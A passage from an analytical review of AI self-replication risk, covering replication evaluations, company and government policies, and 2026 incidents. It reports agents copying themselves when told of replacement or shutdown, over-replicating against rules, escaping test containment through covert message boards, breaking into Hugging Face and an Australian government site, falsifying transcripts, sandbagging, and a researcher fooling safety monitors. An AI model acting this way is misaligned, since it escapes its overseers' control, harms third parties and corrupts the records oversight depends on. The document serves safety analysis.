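Several of these estimates are compatible. Wijk and Ngo, for example, can both be right if human-level agents can survive in small numbers but fall ever further behind the leading companies. All the estimates except Halstead and Righetti's assume that an AI model directs the program while it runs. Conficker and Slammer lasted without one, so even Greenblatt's fairly modest level is a guess about what an agent needs when it has to keep finding money, hardware and ways around obstacles, not a minimum for software in general.

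Ngo and Segerie disagreed about how hard people would try to remove the agents. Ngo assumed that people would pursue them constantly. Segerie was not sure people would react at all, since rules strict enough to stop harmful agents might also hinder useful ones. The history of malware suggests that how hard people try depends on whom the agents harm.

It is also unresolved whether anyone could cut off the agents' computing power, which depends on the size of the models. In 2024, Greenblatt and Wijk discussed models that might need several large servers. If a model that runs on a home computer is capable enough, controls on data centres will achieve much less, and the people who secure home computers will matter more than the companies that rent out processors.

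The experts also disagree about whether AI will help defenders more than attackers. Rohlf expected it to help defenders considerably and attackers only marginally. Halstead and Righetti consider the balance uncertain and likely to change over time. Several of their respondents worried about a dangerous period just after a new capability appears.

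## What current evaluations of AI self-replication measure

Greenblatt, Wijk and the others guessed how capable a replicator would have to be. AI companies and government institutes have tested actual models, using three kinds of evaluation. A component test covers one step of self-replication, such as renting a server. An end-to-end test covers the whole process in a single run. A propensity test measures whether a model copies itself without being asked to.

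Evaluations of AI self-replication seem to contradict each other, mostly because each group set the models different tasks and gave them different resources. In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their models could do few of the necessary steps. In March 2025, a Chinese university reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. Another Chinese group later found that over half of the models it tested tended to make too many copies.

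### Tests of single steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, developed RepliBench, a set of 20 component tests. They cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy of the model on it, and keeping access to it. One task requires the model to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another requires it to buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

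AISI nevertheless considered models unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy on the new hardware and keep access to it. The tasks were also simplified, and a real replicator would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing.

A model that averages 60% across separate steps can have a much lower chance of completing the whole process. If there are four steps and success at one doesn't affect success at the next, a model that succeeds 60% of the time at each completes all four in about 13% of attempts. A model that succeeds 95% of the time at the first two and 25% at the last two also averages 60%, but it completes all four in about 6% of attempts. AISI's results look more like the second case, with high success rates on early steps and low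 ones on later steps.

The steps in a real run also depend on each other. Each component test starts from a clean state, but in a full run the model has to continue from whatever it did before, which the small models in Zhou and Freeman's tests had trouble doing. In the study by Air and colleagues, one agent broke into the target and started a second agent to install the copy. The larger Qwen model lost most of its runs at this handover, because the second agent found the model's files in only about 40% of the runs that had gained full control of the target.

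A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Air and colleagues cite an earlier RepliBench result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, measured as the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts reaches 50% on this measure. The measure is reasonable for steps that can fail many times without consequences, such as installing software, but too generous for an identity check, because a provider may well block an account after a few failures.

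A high score on a component test is evidence that the step it tests, at least in simplified form, is not the main obstacle to self-replication. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect RepliBench score would not mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

Failure can be more informative than success, because one impossible step is enough to stop the whole process. But this is true only if the process requires that step. A program that breaks into computers, for example, doesn't have to buy them. The test also has to show what the model can do at its best. According to AISI, testers usually limit how much computing an agent can use, and raising the limit changes the measured capability. Models can also underperform deliberately (sandbagging). AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests and found no model stating that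 it intended to do this, though the search could have missed some cases.

A pass can also be misleading, because a model may have cheated and lack the skill the test is meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

AISI does not appear to have published newer replication scores by late October 2026, so the 60% figure describes models that were more than a year old by then. Related skills have improved quickly since. In one narrow set of cyber tests, the length of the tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and by the spring of 2026 two models had completed one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. The 2025 judgment that real-world success was unlikely may still be right, but it needs to be retested on newer models.

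### A scale that goes higher than its tests

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scales from 0 to 5, one for replication and one for persistence. At level 0 of replication, a program copies a file within its own folder. At level 2 it copies itself to a neighbouring container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. At level 3 it reaches a remote machine, and at level 4 it spreads across a network. At level 0 of persistence, a copy ends when the program that started it ends. At level 2 it restarts on a schedule, and at level 5 it survives in the machine's hardware or the layer of software just above it.

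The researchers gave eight models one attempt at each of five tasks. Each model could run commands in a container, and one task included a second container on the same network. The models succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts, or 65%.

The highest level any model reached was 2 on both scales, but that was also the highest level the tasks tested, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have gone further. The tasks also didn't involve moving a model. Each container had about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of the models in the study, so the models copied the agent's program or some other small file. Raizada and colleagues left out buying computing power because it would have been too complicated to simulate.

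The overall score is hard to interpret as a measure of ability, and the number of tasks passed is a better one. For each task, the score multiplies marks for success, speed, stealth and quality of reasoning, and subtracts for heavy use of resources. The five task scores are then combined by a geometric mean, so a single bad result lowers the overall score sharply. Four scores of 50 and one of 1 have an average of about 40 but a geometric mean of about 23. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed two tasks, tied for first place with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but came last.

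### Tests of the whole process

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 open-weight models at Fudan University. They chose open-weight models so that the copies would not depend on a company's servers. A system succeeded if it created a separate, running copy of itself that responded to a greeting.

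Each model had ten attempts, and 11 models succeeded at least once. The two best, with 123 billion and 32 billion parameters, succeeded seven times. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Models with higher scores on a general benchmark tended to succeed more often.

The researchers gave the models a lot of help. They told each model to copy itself, and they told it where to request a second machine and which login details to use. The second machine was a container on the same physical server, with a suitable GPU. The model's files included scripts for starting the model, but the researchers had removed some items from the list of required software so that the model would have to notice what was missing.

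The models still needed many steps to move the files and get everything running, and they had to fix several errors. But they didn't have to find a machine, break into it or pay for it, and nobody tried to stop them. The study is good evidence that open-weight models of 2024 could install themselves on hardware that someone had given them.

Pan and colleagues argue that OpenAI and Google DeepMind underestimated their models because the companies' tests did not bring out the models' full abilities. They also note that the companies published too little about the software around the models for others to repeat the tests. The claim of underestimation is plausible, since Pan and colleagues succeeded with models that ranked well below the companies' own on general benchmarks.

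But the tasks also differed. The Fudan study's was easier at the start, because the model already had login details and only had to present them to a simplified imitation of a cloud service. Google DeepMind's evaluation included getting access to Google's cloud service, and METR's included getting access to Amazon's. The Fudan task was harder at the end, because it required a full copy of the model that could in principle copy itself again, while the earlier evaluations had models install some other, usually smaller, model.

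The other 21 models failed all ten times, but some of them might still succeed occasionally. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, and a 5% success rate could be enough for a replicator that keeps trying. Pan and colleagues suggest that the ability to self-replicate appears only above a certain score on the general benchmark. This apparent threshold may partly result from the small number of attempts, because models below it could succeed too rarely for ten attempts to detect.

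Pan and colleagues also told one of the models, in a file, that its current version would be permanently shut down and replaced. They asked it to analyse the file and try to keep the system operating during the upgrade. The model copied itself to another machine, which they describe as escape without explicit instructions. But copying is a fairly obvious way to keep a system operating, so they came close to asking for it. They describe a successful case but give no success rate, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would do this.

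### Tests of whether models copy themselves unasked

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tried to measure propensity more systematically. They tested 21 models ten times in each of two situations, without telling them to replicate. Each agent ran as an online service on a group of computers whose management software could start more copies of a service on command. They gave the agent access to this software, operating manuals and past records.

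In the first situation, the service received more requests than it could handle, and the agent was responsible for bringing the load back to a healthy level. Starting more copies is a sensible response and does not by itself indicate a problem, so the researchers measured how often an agent started more copies than it needed. A test that counted only successful replication would not distinguish Claude Sonnet 4 from Qwen2.5-72B, since both made copies in every trial, but Claude made two copies per trial and Qwen an average of 6.6.

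In the second situation, an automatic process kept shrinking the service to free up resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Adding copies to the original group didn't help for long, because the process removed them too. The lasting solution was to start a separate group, which the researchers call an escape. The results for seven of the models were:

| Model | Too many copies, busy service | Too many copies, shrinking service | Started a separate group |
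|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Claude models were the most restrained in the first situation and among the most excessive in the second, while Qwen2.5-72B showed the opposite pattern. A model's result in one situation therefore poorly predicted its behavior in another, and a single score for "propensity to replicate" would hide this variation.

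Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents showed a "pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication", which overstates what they observed. A human administrator who had to keep a service running while something kept deleting it might also start a few spare copies. The agents did an assigned job badly or went further than it required, using permissions the researchers had given them. Such behavior is a real risk for companies that let agents manage their computers, but it is weak evidence that a model would copy itself when no task called for it. With Claude and GPT-4o, only the agent software multiplied, not the models' weights.

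A variation on the first situation is better evidence of propensity. The researchers told four of the models that they were not permitted to use the group's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies, and o4-mini made copies in two of ten trials instead of nine. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters still made copies in nine trials. Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten trials according to the paper's table, although the text describes the Claude models as complying perfectly. The models that made copies broke a stated rule, but they still had orders to fix the overload, and it was hard to do both.

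When Zhang and colleagues added that an agent would be shut down if it failed, o4-mini made copies in three of ten trials instead of two. That difference could easily be chance, but they treat it as a sign that a threat to survival can weaken a model's restraint.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the shrinking service experiment, which is new in version 1.5 of their laboratory's risk assessment. This appears to be the same experiment as Zhang and colleagues' second situation, run by an overlapping team with nearly identical numbers, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. In the full table, the best of the 21 models started a separate group in seven of ten trials, and 14 models never did. Many models kept adding copies to the group that the automatic process was shrinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90 copies across ten trials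 but escaped in only two.

The counts should be read with some caution because the two publications give opposite results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Both also list Qwen2.5-72B as making copies in eight trials but give its total as zero copies, perhaps because the researchers didn't count copies that the process had already removed. The models in the report's replication test date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, although the report evaluates newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for other risks.

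Unlike the other tests, this one had an automatic process that the agents had to survive. However, the process shrank only the original group, and nothing searched for any separate group an agent had started.

Evidence that a model did not try to replicate is weaker still. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no sign of models attempting it spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning they would be replaced. The findings are compatible because the researchers in the 2024 study had staged a situation that gave the models a reason to try. Testers can stage only a few of the situations a widely used model will encounter, and AISI saw a few cases in which models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

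In 2026, AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. Going by AISI's description, the agents did not self-replicate, but the incident is a reason not to rely too heavily on a clean record from 2025.

### Anthropic's policy, from trigger to risk report

A test result changes what a company does only if someone has promised to act on it or is legally required to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that ties safeguards to what models can do, originally included such a promise for replication tests. Under the first version, from September 2023, early signs of autonomous replication would trigger a stricter set of security and safety measures called ASL-3. The threshold was an average success rate of 50% on a list of component tasks.

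Air and colleagues describe how this role shrank. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that didn't require ASL-3, and version 3.0, from February 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one of the two main thresholds in version 2.0 was the ability to do complex AI research independently. The checkpoint concerned general skill at software tasks that take a person several hours, and reaching it would trigger further evaluation. Anthropic seems to have regarded general autonomy as a warning sign and automated AI research as the more serious danger.

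Anthropic (2026) gave broad reasons for version 3.0, saying it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and version 3.4 was still current in early December.

The main chapters of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review, while the notes on safety levels such as ASL-3 are in an appendix. A worrying test result is now more likely to become part of an argument in a risk report than to trigger a fixed response. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) starts with the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, which is broad enough to include a model that copies itself out of the company's control. It also discusses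 protecting the weights, which would make such an escape harder.

The change had less practical effect than its wording suggests. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 measures to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons, so its most capable models already had the stricter safeguards.

### OpenAI's policy and the objections

OpenAI made a similar change. The 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework listed self-replication with minimal human instruction among the critical risks of model autonomy, as Pan and colleagues note. That version barred OpenAI from releasing a model if its risk in any tracked category remained above "medium" after safeguards. Version 2, from April 2025, moved self-replication to a list of research topics. Air and colleagues point out that self-replication therefore no longer affects whether OpenAI may release a model.

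OpenAI said it left replication out because it now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It judged that replication did not yet meet all five criteria. The last criterion is an odd reason to leave replication out, since the main worry is that nobody could remove a population of copies. Severity is a better reason, because a few copies on rented servers may do little harm, as Richard Ngo argued in 2024.

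METR responded to this argument in its 2024 work on rogue replication, which Pan and colleagues quote, by saying that replication makes other dangers worse. The harm an agent can do is limited as long as people can catch it and shut it down, but an agent that can copy itself elsewhere may escape that limit. If METR is right, a company that considers only the harm replication does by itself will underestimate its importance.

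The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants to prohibit even failed attempts at self-replication, because they indicate unacceptable intent. His rule would attach consequences to the results of propensity tests, which currently influence releases even less than capability tests do. It would also require a clear definition of self-replication, since a model that starts an extra copy of a busy service has also replicated, and many companies would want it to do so. In a statement, Yoshua Bengio and others allow for this by opposing only replication without explicit human approval and assistance.

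These general arguments are not replies to the companies' revisions, but SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, did criticise Anthropic's 2024 revision. It mainly objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds with qualitative descriptions, which make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The companies have a reasonable defence on the old thresholds. By summer 2025, two models scored above 60% on AISI's tests, yet AISI still thought they would probably fail in the real world. AISI's tasks differed from Anthropic's, but a similar 50% threshold would have forced a company to act on weak evidence. This is a better argument for a harder test, such as an end-to-end run against well-maintained machines, than for having no threshold.

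The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers added sections on autonomous replication and adaptation to their safety frameworks in 2025, but that the frameworks differ in their thresholds and in what they require if a model crosses one. Some require deleting the model's weights, while others require only pausing development.

### Government rules

In a non-binding statement at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, ministers recognised that models able or inclined to replicate without explicit human approval could pose severe risks. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the possible risks from those models. The Act's preamble includes models making copies of themselves among these risks.

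The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it must assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and consider a model's ability to replicate as a possible contributor. But they set their own levels of acceptable risk, and the code doesn't name a test or score that would block a release. A signatory should take a high score on a replication test into account, but can still conclude that the overall risk is acceptable.

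AISI does its testing in Britain, where the results have even less direct legal force. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes an approach in which regulators respond to how people use AI in particular settings and avoid rigid general rules. AISI shares its findings with ministers and companies, but a model could pass every task in RepliBench without automatically triggering a legal restriction.

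## Whether the evaluations test what made past software hard to remove

A legal limit based on a replication score would be useful only if the test measured something that helps a population of copies last. The malware record and the mathematical models link persistence to five factors. The table compares these factors with what each of the three kinds of evaluation measures.

| What helped populations last | Component tests | End-to-end tests | Propensity tests |
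|---|---|---|---|
| Copies spread faster than people removed them (Conficker until about 2010) | Success at separate steps | Success per attempt, sometimes time per copy | Number of surplus copies; in one experiment, an automatic process deleted some |
| A reservoir of machines that nobody repaired (Slammer, Mirai) | Nothing | Nothing, because researchers supply the targets | Nothing |
| No centre for defenders to seize (Sality) | Nothing | Whether a copy can run on its own weights | Whether an agent starts a separate group of copies |
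| Operators who came back and rebuilt (TrickBot, Emotet) | Some of an operator's tasks, such as getting money and renting computers | Nothing, because the run ends once a copy works | Nothing |
| Hosts who wanted to keep a copy (chain letters, Bitcoin) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Most of the filled cells in the table are about making copies, and almost none are about losing them, though a population's survival depends on both. The Toronto worm experiment came closer to testing a reservoir, because the program had to find its own targets, but the researchers had decided in advance how many of the 33 machines would be vulnerable.

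These gaps may not matter much if a replicator mainly lacks skill at making copies. AI replication researchers could reasonably disagree about that.

### The case for measuring populations

An evaluation of one agent in one run measures what that agent can do on the machines it is given. By 2014, the Conficker worm had nearly vanished from Britain's academic network but was still common in other places. Its code was the same everywhere, so a test of its skill would have given the same score in both.

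An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 is newer evidence for this view, although the agents involved did not copy themselves. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents the company meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages on a shared server. They then got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test.

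*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that produced information for the others. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

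A test of one isolated agent could not have measured this. Even a test with several agents might have missed it, because only a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched found the board and took part.

The test conditions also mattered a great deal. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. Agents with a task they could finish had much less reason to look for help. After the incident, the company built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during this kind of test. According to OpenAI, this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. A propensity score therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and a replicator's setting would change every time it reached a new machine.

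Deleting the messages had no lasting effect either. On 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline after the agents overloaded it, and the later rebuild erased the board. By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up another board by a different method. OpenAI notes that it had trained the model behind these agents while the earlier board existed. The model may therefore have learned to look for such a channel, in which case the tendency was in its weights and clearing a server could not remove it. Emotet's operators likewise still knew how to run a botnet after police deleted their software.

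### The case for measuring individual skill

A program that carries a capable model usually needs scarce GPUs, so the neglected household devices that sustained Mirai are currently of little use to it. It also has no operator, so it has to rent new servers itself and find another flaw when owners fix the old one.

On this view, evaluations are right to test the skill of a single agent, because a population never starts if its members can't get the model running anywhere. A program like Opus 4, which rarely got a working model onto the machines it broke into, would have died out no matter how many unpatched machines there were.

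The Hugging Face incident supports this argument too. OpenAI attributes the main intrusion to one highly capable research model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable size, took part in the same test but played a smaller role. The comparison is rough because the number of agents running each model isn't public, but being in a large group apparently did not make every model equally dangerous.

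Even if individual skill is the right thing to measure, the existing evaluations leave out some important skills. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or a good model of an opponent. A botnet's operator needs these abilities after a takedown, but renting a server or copying a file in a laboratory requires little of them.

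In May 2026, METR judged that agents inside these companies in February and March could plausibly have started a small group of agents running without permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. In *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, Vermes quotes METR as expecting such groups to become substantially harder to stop "in the coming months".

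For replicators that carry a large model, the skill argument is probably the stronger one today. It gets weaker as models small enough to run on household devices become more capable, and it has little bearing on agents that use a model hosted by a provider or on copies that people choose to host.

### How to read a 6% success rate

Even where skill is the right thing to test, population growth depends on both the success rate and the number of attempts each copy makes before somebody removes it. In the third step of Palisade's chains, copies of the larger Qwen model succeeded in 6% of attempts, excluding refusals. The population grows only if copies average more than one successor each, which at that rate takes an average of more than about 17 attempts per copy (1/0.06).

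A copy that gets 5 attempts has 0.3 successors on average, so its population soon dies out. A copy that gets 20 has 1.2, which is enough for growth, although in the branching process most lines starting from a single copy would still fail. A much more skilful program with a 60% success rate dies out if its copies get only one attempt each. Neither a low score nor a fairly high one is therefore enough to determine whether a population would grow.

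Slammer is an extreme example. Roughly 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to machines it could infect, so a random attempt had about one chance in 57,000 of reaching one. It would almost certainly have scored zero in an evaluation with ten attempts. But an early copy made about 4,000 attempts a second, so it found a vulnerable machine about every 14 seconds.

A program that carries a large model can't make up for low skill in this way, because Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make one successful copy. Suppose each copy makes one attempt an hour and lasts ten days, about as long as the shorter estimate for Mirai infections. Each copy then gets 240 attempts, and the population shrinks if fewer than about 0.4% of them succeed. A low enough score can therefore rule out growth if testers also know how often copies try and how long they last.

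A model would have to fail about 720 times in a row before testers could be 95% confident that its success rate was below 0.4%. The Fudan researchers gave each model ten attempts. Palisade ran many more, but its 6% success rate still appears to come from six successes in roughly 100 runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 3% to just over 12%, so a copy could need as few as 8 attempts or as many as 36.

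All of these figures assume that each attempt is independent of the others. If a model fails because it can never get into a certain kind of machine, trying again on the same machine won't help. A copy would then need access to more than 17 different machines, on average, and whether it could find them depends on the reservoir. More runs against the same laboratory target can make a score more precise, but they can't show how many similar machines exist elsewhere.

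### How long people took to notice the agents

How many attempts a copy gets depends on how soon somebody notices it and acts. Four incidents in 2026 provide some evidence of how long that takes. In each, AI agents took unauthorised actions on real systems, and the companies or their victims later published dates.

The slowest response followed a breach of an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into the site and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after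 the breach.

The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reports that the prime minister complained about the delay.

Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it told the agency, and five more before the agency confirmed the problem, so only part of the delay was a failure to detect the breach. A population of copies doubling every three days could have doubled 18 times in those first 54 days. But it would probably have become easy to notice well before then, whereas this agent acted briefly. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had kept access to the site.

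Anthropic also took 81 days to discover and report something its model had done. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

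This is weak evidence about replicators, because a single web form is much harder to notice than a copy that keeps using a processor. But it came from an ordinary task, and the developer was well placed to see what its own model was doing. A computer's owner who doesn't know a model is running on it would have fewer clues.

The UK institute AISI lost control of agents during one of its own cyber tests. It has since examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's programs depend on), tightened the security of its evaluations, and described the work that remains. In a new test that simulates such situations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI's loss of control shows that even an organisation that specialises in testing for dangerous capabilities can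 fail to contain the agents it is testing, so a replication test needs people ready to stop it.

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face attack. An agent left the first message on 12 May. In late May, an internal team saw the message board in use and noticed some agents had reached the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to the agents but decided the test could continue. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate its agents' role.

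The later response was much faster. OpenAI says its staff, in the first hours of 20 July, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. On 29 July, they found and stopped one more version, which had been producing little traffic.

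Detection here involved at least three delays: a tool had to raise an alert, somebody had to understand it, and somebody had to decide to act. The 27 June alert worked, but the decision to let the test continue gave the agents more time. With Conficker too, people knew about infected machines long before anyone cleaned them. A published "time to detect" could therefore be short even if removal took months.

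OpenAI's quick removal doesn't show how quickly anyone could remove a replicator from the internet. OpenAI had started every agent, owned most of the systems involved, and could end the agents' runs, just as university administrators could switch off machines infected with the Morris worm. Wijk and colleagues found that more agents joined the board when OpenAI launched new batches, and that the attack wound down after many runs ended on 12 July. Agents didn't produce a self-sustaining population in any of the four incidents, so the dates are evidence mainly about detection and response, and only slightly about persistence.

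### Containment plans and defender-side measurements

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded in September, largely from the Hugging Face attack, that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Companies therefore need to know what they will do when agents get out. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026) reports that few of the top AI companies had published a plan for shutting down a model that resists human control. The finding comes from Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation concerned with safety practices for advanced AI.

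A company may keep a good plan private, perhaps to avoid helping an attacker, but outsiders then can't check who has the authority to stop a run or whether anyone has practised doing it. The 27 June decision suggests that this authority matters at least as much as the monitoring. Even a good plan mostly covers the company's own computers. The company would need help from internet providers, hosting companies and the machines' owners to deal with copies running elsewhere.

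A few measurements of the defence are public, mostly about detection. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. An AI agent usually has to reason in text that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors in this way. AISI also has a team that tries to defeat the internal monitors of leading AI companies.

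OpenAI ran the automatic review system used in its products on some records from the Hugging Face incident, and says the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but the company doesn't say how many harmless actions the system would also have flagged. Too many false alarms could have led the on-call staff to dismiss real ones.

Records of agents' behaviour may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small parts. Measuring detection time from such transcripts could therefore put the start of an incident too late or miss the incident. Logs from the servers and networks the agents used would help to check the transcripts.

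Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has improved its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That is a useful standard for the first stage of a response. The company could also publish how long responders take to understand an alert and shut the intruder out.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies systematically log agent incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The proposal focuses on why agents misbehave. If companies also recorded when each incident began, when somebody noticed it and when it ended, the logs would provide detection and removal times for many incidents instead of the handful that became news.

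Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how long it takes to remove copies of a program that carries an AI model from machines the defender doesn't own. Researchers have measured this for conventional malware, for example in the Dutch experiment with Mirai. They could partly fill the gap by repeating the Toronto experiment while another team repaired the machines. The result would apply only to a network with attentive staff, so a realistic estimate for household devices would also require data on how many owners respond when their provider contacts them.
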